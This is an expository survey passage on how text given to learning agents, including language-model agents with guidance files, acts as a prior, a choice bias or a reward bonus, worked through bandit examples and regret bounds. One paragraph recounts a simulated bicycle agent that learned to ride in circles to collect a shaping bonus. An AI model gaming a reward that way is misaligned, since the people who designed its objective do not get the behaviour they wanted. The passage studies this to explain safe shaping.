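# Instructions as prior knowledge for agents that learn from experience

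## What it means for an instruction to act as a prior

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error. An agent is anything that takes actions and receives rewards for them, such as a robot, a game-playing program, a person in a laboratory, or a language model (a program that has learned to predict text) with tools to act through. Agents don't have to discover everything themselves, because people also give them text. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, trace that idea to 1959, when the computer scientist John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker", a program that could learn by being told. A "directive" is any text that someone gives an agent to guide what it does or believes, such as a line of advice, a manual, a rule, or the system prompt that a developer places before a user's conversation with a model.

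Some instructions act as priors, but treating others that way is a serious mistake. A prior is what a learner believes before it has evidence of its own, stated as probabilities. When an instruction acts as a prior, a good one reduces the number of trials the agent needs and a bad one increases it, but in both cases experience eventually determines what the agent believes. The two kinds of instruction are easy to confuse because they can produce the same behaviour at first.

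### The agent and where it keeps what it learns

In the standard setup, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule, learned or given, that it uses to pick an action in each state. Learning means changing the policy to get more reward over the long run. The simplest case is a bandit task, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose.

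Many learning algorithms keep a running value for each option. In the usual rule, as given by Bolenz, Reiter and Eppinger (2017) in *Developmental Changes in Learning*, the learner subtracts the expected reward from the reward received, multiplies the difference by a learning rate between 0 and 1, and adds the result to the old value. A separate rule turns values into choices, generally with some randomness, so the learner usually but not always takes the option that looks best. Some of the other choices are exploration, in which the learner tries an option to learn about it even though another currently looks better. Text can act on either the values or the choices.

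A language-model agent can store what it learns in three places, which *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares with the kinds of human memory. The most immediate is the current prompt, the text that the model processes on a given call, including the directive and the record of what has happened so far. The prompt is limited in length, and the model tends to attend more to its beginning and end than to its middle. Its contents are lost when the session ends.

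Written notes last longer. They are files or databases outside the model that the agent or a person writes and the agent later reads. One example is a guidance file, a standing document such as AGENTS.md that an agent reads when it starts work. Notes don't change the model. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) formalizes the output as depending on fixed weights and whatever the agent retrieves, so a note has no effect unless the agent retrieves it.

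The weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training changes and that persist when the prompt is gone. An agent can use knowledge stored there without looking it up, but *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes that knowledge as hard to audit, hard to delete and expensive to update, which is why most working agents rely on stores that people can inspect. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) rank the options in much the same way in *Learning to Remember*. *Route to Remember* (2026) describes an attempt to move a user's memory from text into weights. The trained model did well on recent material, but it lost facts as they aged and could not detect when a fact had never been recorded.

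The storage location matters because a prior can lose influence only where evidence accumulates. If an agent starts every session with the same guidance file and keeps no notes or weight changes from the previous session, the file's claims regain their full influence each time. The agent may stop relying on a false claim during one session, then rely on it again in the next.

### A worked example

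Suppose a developer tells an agent that option D succeeds 80% of the time, when it actually succeeds 40% of the time. The agent has one alternative, which it knows succeeds 60% of the time.

To treat the developer's sentence as a prior, the agent needs two numbers, the success rate that the sentence gives and how much to trust it. The Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the possible values of an unknown success rate, is a convenient way to represent both. An agent with the prior Beta(8, 2) is in the same position as one that has already seen D succeed 8 times and fail twice. Its average estimate is 8/10, or 80%, and the sentence counts for as much as 10 trials. The agent then combines this prior with its evidence, the outcomes it sees, by adding 1 to the first number for every success and 1 to the second for every failure. The result is its posterior. *The Role of Frontostriatal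 Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning* (Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill, 2018) fits a Bayesian model to people's behavior that uses the same rule but also makes old counts decay.

The learner starts by choosing D because its estimated payoff rate is 80%, against 60% for the alternative. Ten trials of D produce 4 payoffs and 6 failures on average, which makes the posterior Beta(12, 8). Its mean is 60%, so D no longer looks better than the alternative. If the learner instead trusts the sentence as much as 100 trials, the prior is Beta(80, 20), and it takes about 100 trials, with 40 payoffs and 60 failures, to reach Beta(120, 80) and bring the mean down to 60%.

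The general case needs one line of algebra. Let m₀ be the claimed rate, n₀ the number of trials that the claim is worth, q the true rate and c the rate of the alternative. After n trials of D the estimate is on average (n₀m₀ + nq)/(n₀ + n). Setting this equal to c and solving gives

n = n₀(m₀ − c)/(c − q)

for a false claim that puts D above the alternative when it is really below it. The time to abandon bad advice grows in proportion to the trust placed in it, and it grows without limit as D's true rate approaches that of the alternative. That second part is less alarming than it looks. Each trial of D costs c − q on average, so the total loss up to the turning point is n₀(m₀ − c), and the true rate has dropped out. In the example the loss is 2 payoffs for the weak prior and 20 for the strong one. Were D's true rate 55% instead of 40%, the learner with the weak prior would need 40 trials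 to give it up, and would still lose only 2 payoffs. This loss is its regret, the reward a learner lost over a period compared with always taking the best option.

These are averages, and individual learners vary widely. With the weak prior, four failures in a row bring the estimate below 60%, and about one learner in eight starts with four failures. A few early successes can keep another learner on D for twenty trials or more. The formula also assumes that D's rate stays fixed, that the learner always chooses the option that looks best, and that it counts every outcome at face value. The formula does not apply to a false warning, because a learner that avoids D collects no evidence about D.

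With enough trials, the two priors lead to about the same estimate. The weak prior gives about 44% after 100 trials, and the strong prior gives about 44% after 1,000. A prior is said to wash out when its influence shrinks towards nothing.

The developer's sentence supplies the 80% but not n₀, the weight it receives, which comes from the reader or whoever designed the reader. In simple learning algorithms, a designer sets this weight, sometimes without meaning to. If the instruction only changes an option's starting value, as Bolenz and colleagues suggest, the learning rate determines how long that value lasts. With a rate of 0.1, the average estimate of D falls below 60% on the seventh trial, however trustworthy the source. Nobody writes down n₀ for a language model, so researchers can only infer it from the model's behavior.

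### Five ways text can act

An agent may follow an instruction without holding any belief about it. An instruction can affect the agent's starting belief, the options it tries, how it weighs outcomes, the choice itself, or the goal. Only an instruction that affects the starting belief is a prior in the strict sense, because only that kind is represented as a probability that evidence can outweigh.

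An instruction interferes least with the agent when it only influences which actions the agent tries. Najar and Chetouani call this decision biasing: advice narrows or overrides the agent's options at a given step without changing its internal variables. The agent learns only from what happens when it follows the advice. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) similarly uses "guidance" to mean human input that biases exploration. This influence can be temporary. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), the agent learns ordinary values from the real rewards, adds a separate term for the advice when it chooses an action, and reduces the weight on that term to zero before learning ends. Bad advice then wastes early trials but cannot change the agent's final policy.

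An instruction can also create a learning bias, in which outcomes that agree with the instruction count for more than outcomes that contradict it. Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009) proposed this mechanism for people in *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*. In the version that Tardiff and colleagues write out, one factor raises the learning rate after a gain from the recommended option and another lowers it after a loss. This bias has quite different effects from a prior. Suppose a learner multiplies its learning rate by 1.5 after each payoff from D and divides it by 1.5 after each failure. Its estimate of D settles, on average, at 60%, although D pays 40%. With any stronger bias, D's average estimate stays above the alternative no matter how long the learner continues, because the bias also distorts how it learns from new outcomes.

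Biele, Rieskamp and colleagues (2011), in *The Neural Basis of Following Advice*, model a simpler distortion, in which the learner adds a constant bonus to every outcome of the recommended option, good or bad. In the example, a bonus of more than 0.2 of a payoff would keep D ranked first. Instructions may also slow learning without favoring any option. *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning* found that people's learning rates fell when they acted on instructions, most of all when the instructions contradicted their beliefs.

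A choice bias leaves the learned values unchanged and affects only the choice between options. Tardiff and colleagues model it as a fixed amount that the learner adds to the recommended option's value when comparing it with another. A learner with a push of 0.3 can know that D is rewarded 40% of the time and the alternative 60%, and still favour D, because 0.7 is greater than 0.6. Steering and choice bias work the same way but differ in whether the push ever ends. Whether instructed people show a learning bias or a choice bias is contested. Doll and colleagues found that a learning bias model fitted best, while Tardiff and colleagues found that a choice bias model did.

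Finally, text can change what the agent is trying to achieve. *On the origin of the reward function* considers verbal instruction as one way people might come to treat a neutral outcome as worth pursuing for its own sake. This kind of change overlaps with learning bias. Biele and colleagues interpret their bonus as a sign that following advice is rewarding in itself, which would make it a small change of goal as much as a fault in updating.

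The table shows the predictions for each mechanism when the directive's praise of D is false. The last column assumes that someone removes the directive after the agent has had long experience.

| Text acts on | First choice | Time to abandon bad advice | After long experience | After the text is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief (prior) | D | n₀(m₀ − c)/(c − q) trials on average | The prior has washed out | Almost nothing changes |
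| Which options get tried | D | As long as the steering lasts | Same as without the text, once the steering has ended | Nothing changes, or the agent drops D at once if the steering was still on |
| How outcomes count (learning bias) | No push from the bias itself | Longer than without it; under a strong bias, average experience never suffices | D's value stays too high | The false value remains until fresh, undistorted outcomes correct it |
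| The choice itself (choice bias) | D, if the push is large enough | No end, if the push exceeds the true gap in value | The agent still favours D, though it values D correctly | The agent switches to the better option at once |
| The goal | Whatever serves the stated goal | Payoffs do not settle it | The goal stays | The goal lapses with the text, unless training has put it into the weights |

The mechanisms differ little in the first column, so researchers who stop an experiment after a few trials will often mistake one for another. Biele and colleagues compared the prior and the bonus in simulations of a bandit task with four options and 100 trials. The prior influenced early choices and then faded, while the bonus kept raising the recommended option's share of choices to the end. More surprisingly, learners with the bonus earned more reward in most settings, even when half the advice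 was bad. Good advice kept increasing reward under the bonus, whereas bad advice under the prior kept the learner from the better options until it had unlearned the advice. The exception was a hard task with a large bonus, where bad advice could make a poor option permanently look better than the good ones. The set-up probably explains some of the prior's disadvantage, since the simulations scaled the starting expectation with the number of trials, which can make a prior very slow to unlearn. Still, the result shows that the learner with the more accurate beliefs doesn't always collect the most reward.

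Removing the instruction is in principle the sharpest test of whether it acts as a prior, but people cannot unread an instruction. Tardiff and colleagues approximate removal with a test phase after training, in which participants choose between new pairings of the same symbols without feedback. Two of the symbols had the same reward rate, but the experimenters had praised only one, so any preference between them reflects the instruction. The test alone cannot rule out that participants who remember the praise are still applying a push toward that symbol. With a language-model agent, an experimenter can delete the instruction and run the agent again, though any remaining notes or outcomes gathered under the instruction may still carry its influence.

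### Claims, goals and prohibitions

"Option D pays off 80% of the time" is a claim about the world, so an agent can test it against the payoffs it observes. "Never choose option D" is a rule, and even if the agent somehow learned that D pays off 95% of the time, it would not have learned whether it may choose D. If it still avoids D after a thousand trials, it may be doing exactly what the rule's author wanted. But if it held to the 80% estimate through a thousand trials that contradicted it, it would have failed to learn.

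Instructions used in practice mix claims about what works with statements of what the author wants, often in one sentence. Suppose a guidance file contains the line "run tests on the staging server", where staging is a copy of the live system that customers do not use. The author may think staging is faster, or may believe that nobody should run tests on the live server because it holds customers' data. An agent that discovers the live server is faster has refuted the first reason but not the second. Its reward, such as the number of tests finished per hour, cannot show which reason the author had, but a message from the author could. An agent can therefore hold a prior about what the author wants, but it should revise that prior using evidence from the author, not from its reward.

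The usual taxonomies do not draw this distinction. Najar and Chetouani divide the advice people give before learning starts into general instructions, which specify what to do in which situation, and general constraints, which include domain concepts, behavioural constraints and performance heuristics. The second category mixes heuristics, which can turn out to be false, with behavioural constraints, which usually cannot, or at least not because following them earns a poor reward. *Select-to-Act* (Zhang, Koziak and Guo, 2026) comes closer with a distinction it takes from an earlier survey. In language-assisted learning, the text helps with a task the agent could in principle solve without it. In language-conditional learning, the text is part of the problem, and an agent without it would not know what to do. The paper's own set-up adds written tips to the usual task description and leaves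 the reward function unchanged, so a tip can help or mislead the agent but cannot redefine success. Most people who write guidance files can also include instructions that change what counts as success.

An instruction's effect is harder to interpret as a prior when the agent values compliance for its own sake. *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes in human advice-taking* distinguishes people who follow advice because the adviser has been right before from people who value following advice in general, perhaps out of respect or reciprocity. A run of bad outcomes should discourage the first group but gives the second no particular reason to stop. The second group's behaviour can therefore look like a very strong prior, and an experimenter who models it only as a prior will report an implausibly large n₀.

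### Head start, learning speed and final level

Saying that an instruction "helped an agent learn" can mean three things. It may have given the agent a head start, which is better performance on the first attempts, before any learning has taken place. It may have increased learning speed, so that the agent needed less experience to reach a given level. Learning speed is measured separately from the head start where the data allow. Or it may have raised the final level, where performance settles once more experience no longer improves it.

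The first two are easy to confuse. An agent without a directive might start at 40% success and reach 80% after 100 trials, while one with a directive starts at 60% and reaches 80% after 50. The second agent gets there in half the time, but both gain 0.4 percentage points per trial, so the directive raised the starting point without changing the rate of learning. In the extreme case of a perfectly accurate directive, where D really does yield a reward 80% of the time, the agent would choose D from the first trial and have no learning left to speed up.

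False praise, taken as a prior, lowers the agent's initial performance, so it earns 40% at first where it could have earned 60%. It recovers after ten trials or a hundred, and its final performance is unharmed. A strong learning bias or choice bias can lower final performance as well, and a score averaged over the whole run will not show which of these has happened. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* separates learning speed from final performance. With good advice, its agent approached the best behaviour sooner than an ordinary learner in both test tasks, and the decaying weight on the advice guaranteed that it could not change final performance. A study that gives each agent a single attempt per task, with and without a directive, and lets it keep nothing between tasks can measure only the directive's effect on initial performance.

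## What theory predicts about good and bad priors

True advice reduces the number of trials a learner needs to rule out bad options. Most of the exact results on this effect concern Thompson sampling, a method for bandit tasks that William Thompson proposed in 1933. On each round, the learner draws one possible state of the world at random from its posterior and takes the option that would be best if the draw were true. If the learner believes an option has a 30% chance of being the best, it therefore chooses that option with 30% probability. The method suits the study of advice because the prior is an explicit input and the learner's uncertainty determines how much it explores.

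### How much true advice saves

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, proved an upper limit on regret after T rounds:

expected regret ≤ √(Γ × H × T)

H is the entropy of the best option, which measures how uncertain the learner is at the start about which option is best. If all options are equally likely to be best, H is the base-2 logarithm of their number, so 16 options give 4 bits and 2 options give 1 bit. Γ is an upper limit on the "information ratio", which is a round's squared expected regret divided by the information it yields about which option is best. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes this ratio as roughly the cost per bit.

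If the ratio is at most Γ, the learner can lose a lot in a round only when it also learns a lot about which option is best. It can learn at most H in total, because H is its initial uncertainty about the best option. The loss in each round is at most √(Γ × information gained), and the sum of these square roots is largest when the learner gains the same amount of information, H/T, in every round. The total loss over T rounds is therefore at most T × √(ΓH/T), which equals √(ΓHT).

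Suppose 16 options are equally likely to be best, and a developer truthfully writes that the best one is either the third or the eleventh. The entropy drops from 4 bits to 1. The limit on regret is proportional to the square root of entropy, so it halves if Γ stays the same. Γ does so when each round reveals the payoff every option would have given (Γ is then at most 1/2), or when payoffs are a weighted sum of d known features (at most d/2). If the options are unrelated, Γ is at most half the number of remaining options, so it falls from 8 to 1 and the limit shrinks by a factor of about 5.7. For payoffs between 0 and 1 over 1,000 rounds, the limit falls from 149 to 26.

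Advice can be valuable without ruling anything out. If the developer writes that the third option is best with 90% probability, and the learner spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining fifteen, the entropy is about 0.86 bits. That is slightly better than narrowing the field to two options with certainty, provided the 90% is accurate. Text can also help without favouring any option. If the developer explains that payoffs depend on only two listed features, the ceiling on Γ falls from 8 to 1 and the limit falls by a factor of 2.8, because each trial now carries information about the other options. Russo and Van Roy call knowledge about the form of the problem "hard" and knowledge about which possibilities are likelier "soft". A manual usually contains both.

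The halving applies to the upper bound on regret, not necessarily to regret itself. The bound also weakens as the number of actions grows. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits* (2024) notes that the entropy can grow without limit as actions are added and is infinite when actions vary continuously, so it uses the entropy of a coarse-grained version of the unknown parameters instead. A worse limitation for the study of instructions is that the bound averages regret over the prior, which assumes that the true state of the world was drawn from that prior. The formula therefore gives zero regret for a learner that is certain of a false claim, because its prior has zero entropy.

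### What a wrong prior costs

To measure the effect of a wrong prior, one has to fix the true state of the world and ask how much probability the learner gave it. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, did this for the smallest interesting case, with two options and two candidate models of their rewards. If p is the prior probability of the true model, worst-case regret over T rounds grows like √(T/p) when p is small and like √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1. Liu and Li proved matching upper and lower bounds, though the upper bounds require that no single outcome reveal too much about which model is true.

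A learner that puts 99% of its prior probability on one hypothesis loses on the order of 0.1√T if that hypothesis is true and 10√T if it is false. Ignoring constants, if the source of the advice is right 99 times in 100, the average loss is about 0.2√T. If the source is right only 90 times in 100 and the learner still trusts it at 99%, the average loss is about 1.1√T, which is no clear improvement on having no advice. This arithmetic is crude, because the constants differ and the worst case is a different problem each time, but it shows how quickly overtrust cancels the benefit of mostly good advice.

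Liu and Li's worst case for small p has two options. The first has a true reward slightly above one half, but the false model predicts slightly below one half. The second has a reward of one half under both models, so the learner learns nothing from trying it. The learner prefers the second option and tries the informative one only about once every 1/p rounds. In the worst case for p close to 1, the false model instead predicts too high a reward for a poor option, and each trial of that option provides evidence against the false model.

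By a rough calculation, the number of trials needed to overturn false praise grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the prior probability of the truth, so cutting p from 1% to 0.01% only doubles it. Overturning a false warning takes a similar number of informative trials, but the same cut makes the learner collect them a hundred times more slowly at the start.

A learner that starts with a reasonable belief in the truth is unlikely to lose it through bad luck. Liu and Li's central lemma concerns p, the probability the learner assigns to the truth. It shows that the average of 1/p over all possible outcomes stays constant as the learner updates. If the learner starts at 50%, that average is always 2, and a standard inequality then implies that the chance of p ever falling to 1% is at most 2%. A wrong prior also hurts algorithms other than Thompson sampling. Liu and Li compared Thompson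 sampling with EXP4, a non-Bayesian algorithm that keeps weights on a set of advisers, and found the same worst-case dependence on the prior up to logarithmic factors.

These results concern long runs. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) points out that over a very long run the prior needs only a "grain of truth", meaning some positive probability on the truth, but that many learners don't have that long. Its example is a news site that can make only a few recommendations before a new visitor leaves. An agent that keeps nothing between sessions is in much the same position.

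For H rounds (H now stands for the length of the run), they proved that Thompson sampling with a wrong prior earns at most

2 × H² × ε × B

less than it would with the right one. B is the largest possible gap between the average payoffs of two options. The error ε is the total variation distance between the priors, meaning the largest disagreement between them about the probability of any event. The square comes from two separate effects. The wrong prior can change the learner's choice in any round with probability up to 2ε, so over the run the chance that its history departs from the right one is up to 2Hε. After a departure, the learner might lose B in each of H rounds.

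With ten rounds (H = 10), payoffs between 0 and 1 and an error ε of 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. With an error of 0.05, the formula gives 10, the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. The guarantee is useful only while ε is below 1/(2H). Simchowitz and colleagues constructed problems with many more options than rounds in which the loss grows with the square of H, so a better proof cannot remove this quadratic growth in general.

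The simulations support the earlier point about hard knowledge. The task had ten rounds and six options, split into two groups of three, and payoffs within each group rose and fell together. A learner that estimated only the average payoffs from earlier episodes levelled off well below one that also estimated the correlations. With enough earlier episodes, the learner that estimated both nearly matched one that had the true prior from the start, not counting what was lost during those earlier episodes.

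### False praise and false warnings

In the false-praise example, where option D paid less than the developer claimed, the learner lost 2 or 20 payoffs depending on how much it trusted the claim. With a false warning, the loss can keep growing for as long as the learner runs. Suppose option E pays off 80% of the time, a guidance file lists its rate as 30%, and the learner knows an alternative that pays off 60% of the time. A learner that always takes the option that looks best never tries E, so it never sees evidence against the file. It loses an average of 0.2 payoffs per round, or 200 after 1,000 rounds. The loss is the same however much the learner trusts the file, because a warning given the weight of one trial keeps it away from E as reliably as one given the weight of a thousand.

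The learner could gather the evidence to correct the error without losing payoffs. If the warning counts for 10 trials, the prior is Beta(3, 7), and 15 trials of E at its true rate would raise the estimate to 60% on average. Those trials would earn the learner 3 more payoffs than the alternative, but it expects them to earn 4 or 5 fewer.

Thompson sampling does better here, but only when trust in the warning is low. With the prior Beta(3, 7), a random draw for E exceeds 60% about 2.5% of the time, so the learner first tries E after about 40 rounds and becomes more likely to choose it again with each success. (Under the equally weak prior for false praise, Beta(8, 2), it would try the praised option in the first round 93% of the time.) If the warning is weighted as 100 trials, the prior is Beta(30, 70), and the chance of such a draw is below one in a billion. In principle this learner still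 explores every option and finds the truth, but no real agent runs long enough for that to matter.

### A prior that experience never overturns

A learner that gives some probability to every possible world can still fail to overcome a bad prior, as Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent too demanding to build, which applies Bayes' rule to all environments that a computer program could generate and then picks the actions with the highest expected future reward. Its prior gives every such environment more than zero probability, so it always contains a grain of truth.

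Their "dogmatic prior" theorem applies to any policy that a program could carry out and any small threshold ε. For each such policy and threshold, there is a prior of this all-inclusive kind under which the agent follows the policy for as long as it expects the policy to earn more than ε. Rewards and expected future reward both lie between 0 and 1.

The dogmatic prior mixes an ordinary prior with a special environment. This environment behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but once the agent deviates, it gives no reward ever again, an outcome called "hell". After scaling, the special environment has a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary prior has a weight of ε/(1 + ε). With a threshold ε of 0.05, the agent starts out about 95% sure that deviating leads to hell.

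As long as the agent obeys, the special environment and the ordinary prior predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can favour one over the other. After a million steps of obeying, its belief in hell is still 95%. If it keeps obeying, it expects some reward above 0.05. If it deviates, it gets nothing with 95% probability and at most 1, the maximum reward, with the remaining 5%. Deviating is therefore worth at most 0.05, so obeying is strictly better. This is also why the agent obeys only while it expects enough reward from doing so. Once it expects almost nothing from obeying, it has little to lose by deviating, and even a 5% chance of something good is worth taking.

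The agent still learns while it obeys. Leike and Hutter cite an earlier result that AIXI's estimate of the reward from its own policy converges to the true value. It therefore learns precisely how much reward obedience brings, but not how much disobedience would bring. In a bandit task, it can stay forever on any option with a nonzero reward. In a task of predicting a sequence of bits, where each correct bit earns 1, it can follow a policy that gets a third of the bits right, although random guessing would get half.

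A pure predictor does not have this problem. With this kind of prior, it makes a limited number of errors on any sequence that a program could generate, and switching to another prior of the same kind changes that limit only by a constant. This is because the predictor receives the next bit whatever it predicted, while an agent observes only the consequences of the actions it took.

The theorem applies generally to Bayesian learners whose priors can include environments like this one, though there are exceptions. In the prediction task, an agent that cares only about the next reward isn't deterred by future penalties. And in a class of environments where every mistake is recoverable, an agent with a growing planning horizon eventually behaves optimally, because its prior can't include a permanent penalty.

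In a guidance file, the equivalent of the dogmatic prior is a line such as "follow this procedure exactly, because any departure causes permanent damage." The claim about damage could be false, but the agent can test it only by doing what the line forbids. The theorem doesn't show that the agent should disobey, because if the claim is true, only an agent that never tests it avoids the damage.

### What exploration can repair

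The direct remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would if it acted only on its beliefs. In the false-warning example, suppose the learner tries E in 5% of rounds regardless of what it believes. With the weak prior, it has its 15 trials after about 300 rounds and switches to E. It loses 57 payoffs before the switch and about 7 over the rest of the first 1,000 rounds, because it still tries the alternative 5% of the time. The total is 64, compared with 200 without this exploration. If the warning had been true, the learner would have lost 15 payoffs over 1,000 rounds by exploring this way. Exploring therefore gives a net gain on average over that period if such warnings are false more than about one time in ten. With the strong prior, the learner would need about 3,000 rounds to change its mind.

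That calculation fails once a single trial can do lasting harm. Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with an extra exploration rule. Its average performance approaches the best achievable from its current situation, whatever its prior, in every environment a program could generate. But an agent can meet that standard by falling into a trap and then behaving optimally inside it. BayesExp also has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. No exploration rule can tell a false warning from a true one without risking the harm it warns of.

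Leike and Hutter also mention optimism as a remedy. An optimistic learner rates each option at the highest payoff that is still plausible given its results, and takes the option with the highest rating. An option it has rarely tried keeps a high rating, so the learner eventually tries it again. Prevost, Mathieu and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies*, tested how much bad information such a learner can tolerate. Their learner starts with results from an earlier, related problem and, for each option, a limit on how much its average payoff may differ between the two problems. Their example is a farmer who uses yields from one plot to choose a fertilizer for another.

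The result depends on the best option's old average plus the allowance. If this sum exceeds the option's true payoff rate, regret grows with the logarithm of T, at a rate no worse than without the record and often better. If it doesn't, but is still above a poorer option's true rate, regret from that poorer option remains logarithmic, with a weaker guarantee. If the sum is at or below the poorer option's rate, the theorem gives no guarantee. This matters over long runs, because going from 1,000 rounds to 100,000 multiplies logarithmic regret by less than two and linear regret by a hundred.

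Prevost and colleagues simulated all three situations with options that paid 0.6, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.35 on average, 500 old results per option and an allowance of 0.05. They changed only the old average of the best option:

| Old average of the best option | With the allowance | Theorem's guarantee against the 0.5 option | Regret in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.63 | Logarithmic, best rate | Almost zero |
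| 0.49 | 0.54 | Logarithmic, weaker rate | Still below that of a learner with no record |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | None | Grows linearly, as the learner takes the 0.5 option on almost every round |

The linear growth in the last row comes from simulation, not from a proof. The mildly wrong record still helped on balance because it was accurate about the poorer options and made it easier for the learner to rule them out.

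The harm comes from underrating the best option, as with the false warning. Overrating is much safer. If every fertilizer did better on the old plot because its soil was richer, the learner can set all the allowances to zero and keep the best guarantee. Optimism fails in the last row because, given the record, the highest value the learner considers plausible for the best option is below what it sees the second-best option earn.

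The size of the record matters too. Prevost and colleagues let it grow with the length of the run, so its influence need not fade. They state, without giving the proof, that if the record has a fixed maximum size, the ordinary logarithmic rate returns even after severe error. In the worked example with option D, the agent can recover from severe error when n₀ is fixed, but may not when n₀ grows as fast as its experience.

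They also show that a learner can't safely use such a record without some idea of how far off it might be. If it must guard against a discrepancy of any size, it can do no better than a learner without a record. Similarly, someone who reads "option E pays 30%" with no hint of how reliable the figure is must either trust it at some risk or ignore it. Records from a competent predecessor may also be less helpful than they look. When an earlier learner had generated the record while trying to earn as much as possible, it had seldom sampled the poor options. The record then saved the new learner less exploration, because those were the options it needed to rule out. In the severe case, this also limited the damage, since the predecessor had collected few misleading results about the option it underrated.

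### A penalty for leaving the instructed policy

Designers who want a learning algorithm to take advice can write the advice as a policy, which gives each option a probability, and penalize the learner for departing from it. They often do this instead of writing down a prior over payoffs. In a one-step problem, the learner then maximizes its expected reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far its probabilities have moved from the instructed ones. A larger λ penalizes the same departure more heavily.

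The solution has a simple form. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one option to another cannot improve the total. That requires the reward of an option, minus λ times the logarithm of the ratio between its new and its instructed probability, to be the same for every option. Solving for the new probability gives

new probability ∝ instructed probability × exp(reward/λ)

Suppose the instruction gives option A a prior probability of 90% and option B 10%, but B earns 1 more than A. The prior odds are 9 to 1 for A, and the reward gap multiplies them by exp(−1/λ). With λ = 1, the odds become 3.3 to 1, so the learner still chooses A 77% of the time. With λ = 0.2, they become about 0.06 to 1, and it chooses A about 6% of the time. The two options are equally likely when λ is roughly 0.46.

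People sometimes call the instructed policy a prior because the formula looks like Bayes' rule, with the instruction as the prior and exp(reward/λ) in place of the evidence. Unlike a Bayesian prior, however, the instruction doesn't lose influence as experience accumulates if λ is fixed. A learner that already knows the rewards exactly still follows the instruction 77% of the time, losing 0.77 per round, and another million trials wouldn't change that. The penalty acts as a choice bias, adding λ times the logarithm of each option's instructed probability to that option's value at the moment of choice. Here, this favours A by 2.2 when λ = 1 and by 0.44 when λ = 0.2. To make the instruction behave like a prior, the designer has to shrink λ as experience accumulates. If λ is 1 divided by the number of trials, for instance, obedience falls to about 31% after three trials and soon becomes negligible.

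The penalty does have an advantage over a greedy learner with a bad prior. With an instruction of 90/10, the learner still tries B some of the time, so it can find out that B is better. An instruction that gives B a probability of exactly zero prohibits B, whether or not its author meant it to, because zero times any reward factor is zero. The algorithm instructRL, which gets the instructed probabilities from a language model, uses a penalty of this kind.

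### Advice as a bonus

The other common method, reward shaping, gives the learner extra reward for doing what the advice recommends. It easily goes wrong. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for leaving a building, and its designer, who knows that the exit is through the kitchen, adds 5 whenever the agent enters the kitchen. Going straight out earns 15. Walking back and forth between the hall and the kitchen earns 20 by the fourth entry, and the total has no upper limit. The bonus has changed the agent's goal, even though the advice was true.

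Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, recount a real case of this kind, a program that earned a bonus for riding a simulated bicycle towards its destination and learned to ride in small circles. They also found the form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state a number, its potential, written Φ. For each move the agent receives

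γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts the next step's reward. Let γ be 1 and give the kitchen a potential of 5 and the hall and the exit a potential of 0. Entering the kitchen now earns 5 and leaving it costs 5, so walking in circles earns nothing. Over a complete run every potential that the agent gains it later gives back, and only the potential of the starting state remains in the total. That amount is the same for every policy, so the policy that was best before the bonus is still best. They proved a converse as well. For any bonus on moves that doesn't have this form, some environment exists in which it changes which policy is best.

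Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent*, then showed that these bonuses amount to a change of starting beliefs. Imagine two learners with the same experiences. One receives the bonus. The other receives no bonus, but its starting value for every action in a state is higher by that state's potential. Write Q for the first learner's values, r for the reward, and s and s′ for the old and new states. After taking action a, the first learner corrects its value in proportion to

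r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′) − Q(s, a)

and the second in proportion to

r + γ max[Q(s′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are the same quantity, so both learners make the same correction. Their values still differ by exactly the potential, and the same argument applies at the next step. The potential is the same for every action in a given state, so it doesn't affect which action looks best or by how much, and both learners choose actions in the same way.

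Potential-based shaping therefore acts as a prior in the sense that experience overwrites it. In the simplest case, with a learning rate of 0.1, the starting value keeps about 35% of its weight after 10 updates and 1% after 44. The effect of most other bonuses does not fade this way. For example, the constant bonus in Biele and colleagues' model is never cancelled by a later deduction.

Because a bandit task has only one state, a potential on states raises the starting value of every option equally and has no effect. To pass on "option D is good", the designer has to raise the starting value of D itself. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that the best policy stays the best under a potential, but not that the learner will find it. If bad advice gives a low potential to the room that leads to the exit, a learner that always takes the action that looks best may settle for a poorer route and never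 enter that room. The learner therefore still needs some reason to explore.

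## Experiments with learning algorithms that were given text

McCarthy wanted his Advice Taker to learn from what people told it. Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, combined that idea with trial-and-error learning. In their method, a person watches the learner and can offer advice at any time, written in a simple programming language. The method inserts the advice directly into the neural network that estimates how good each action is, where further experience can refine it.

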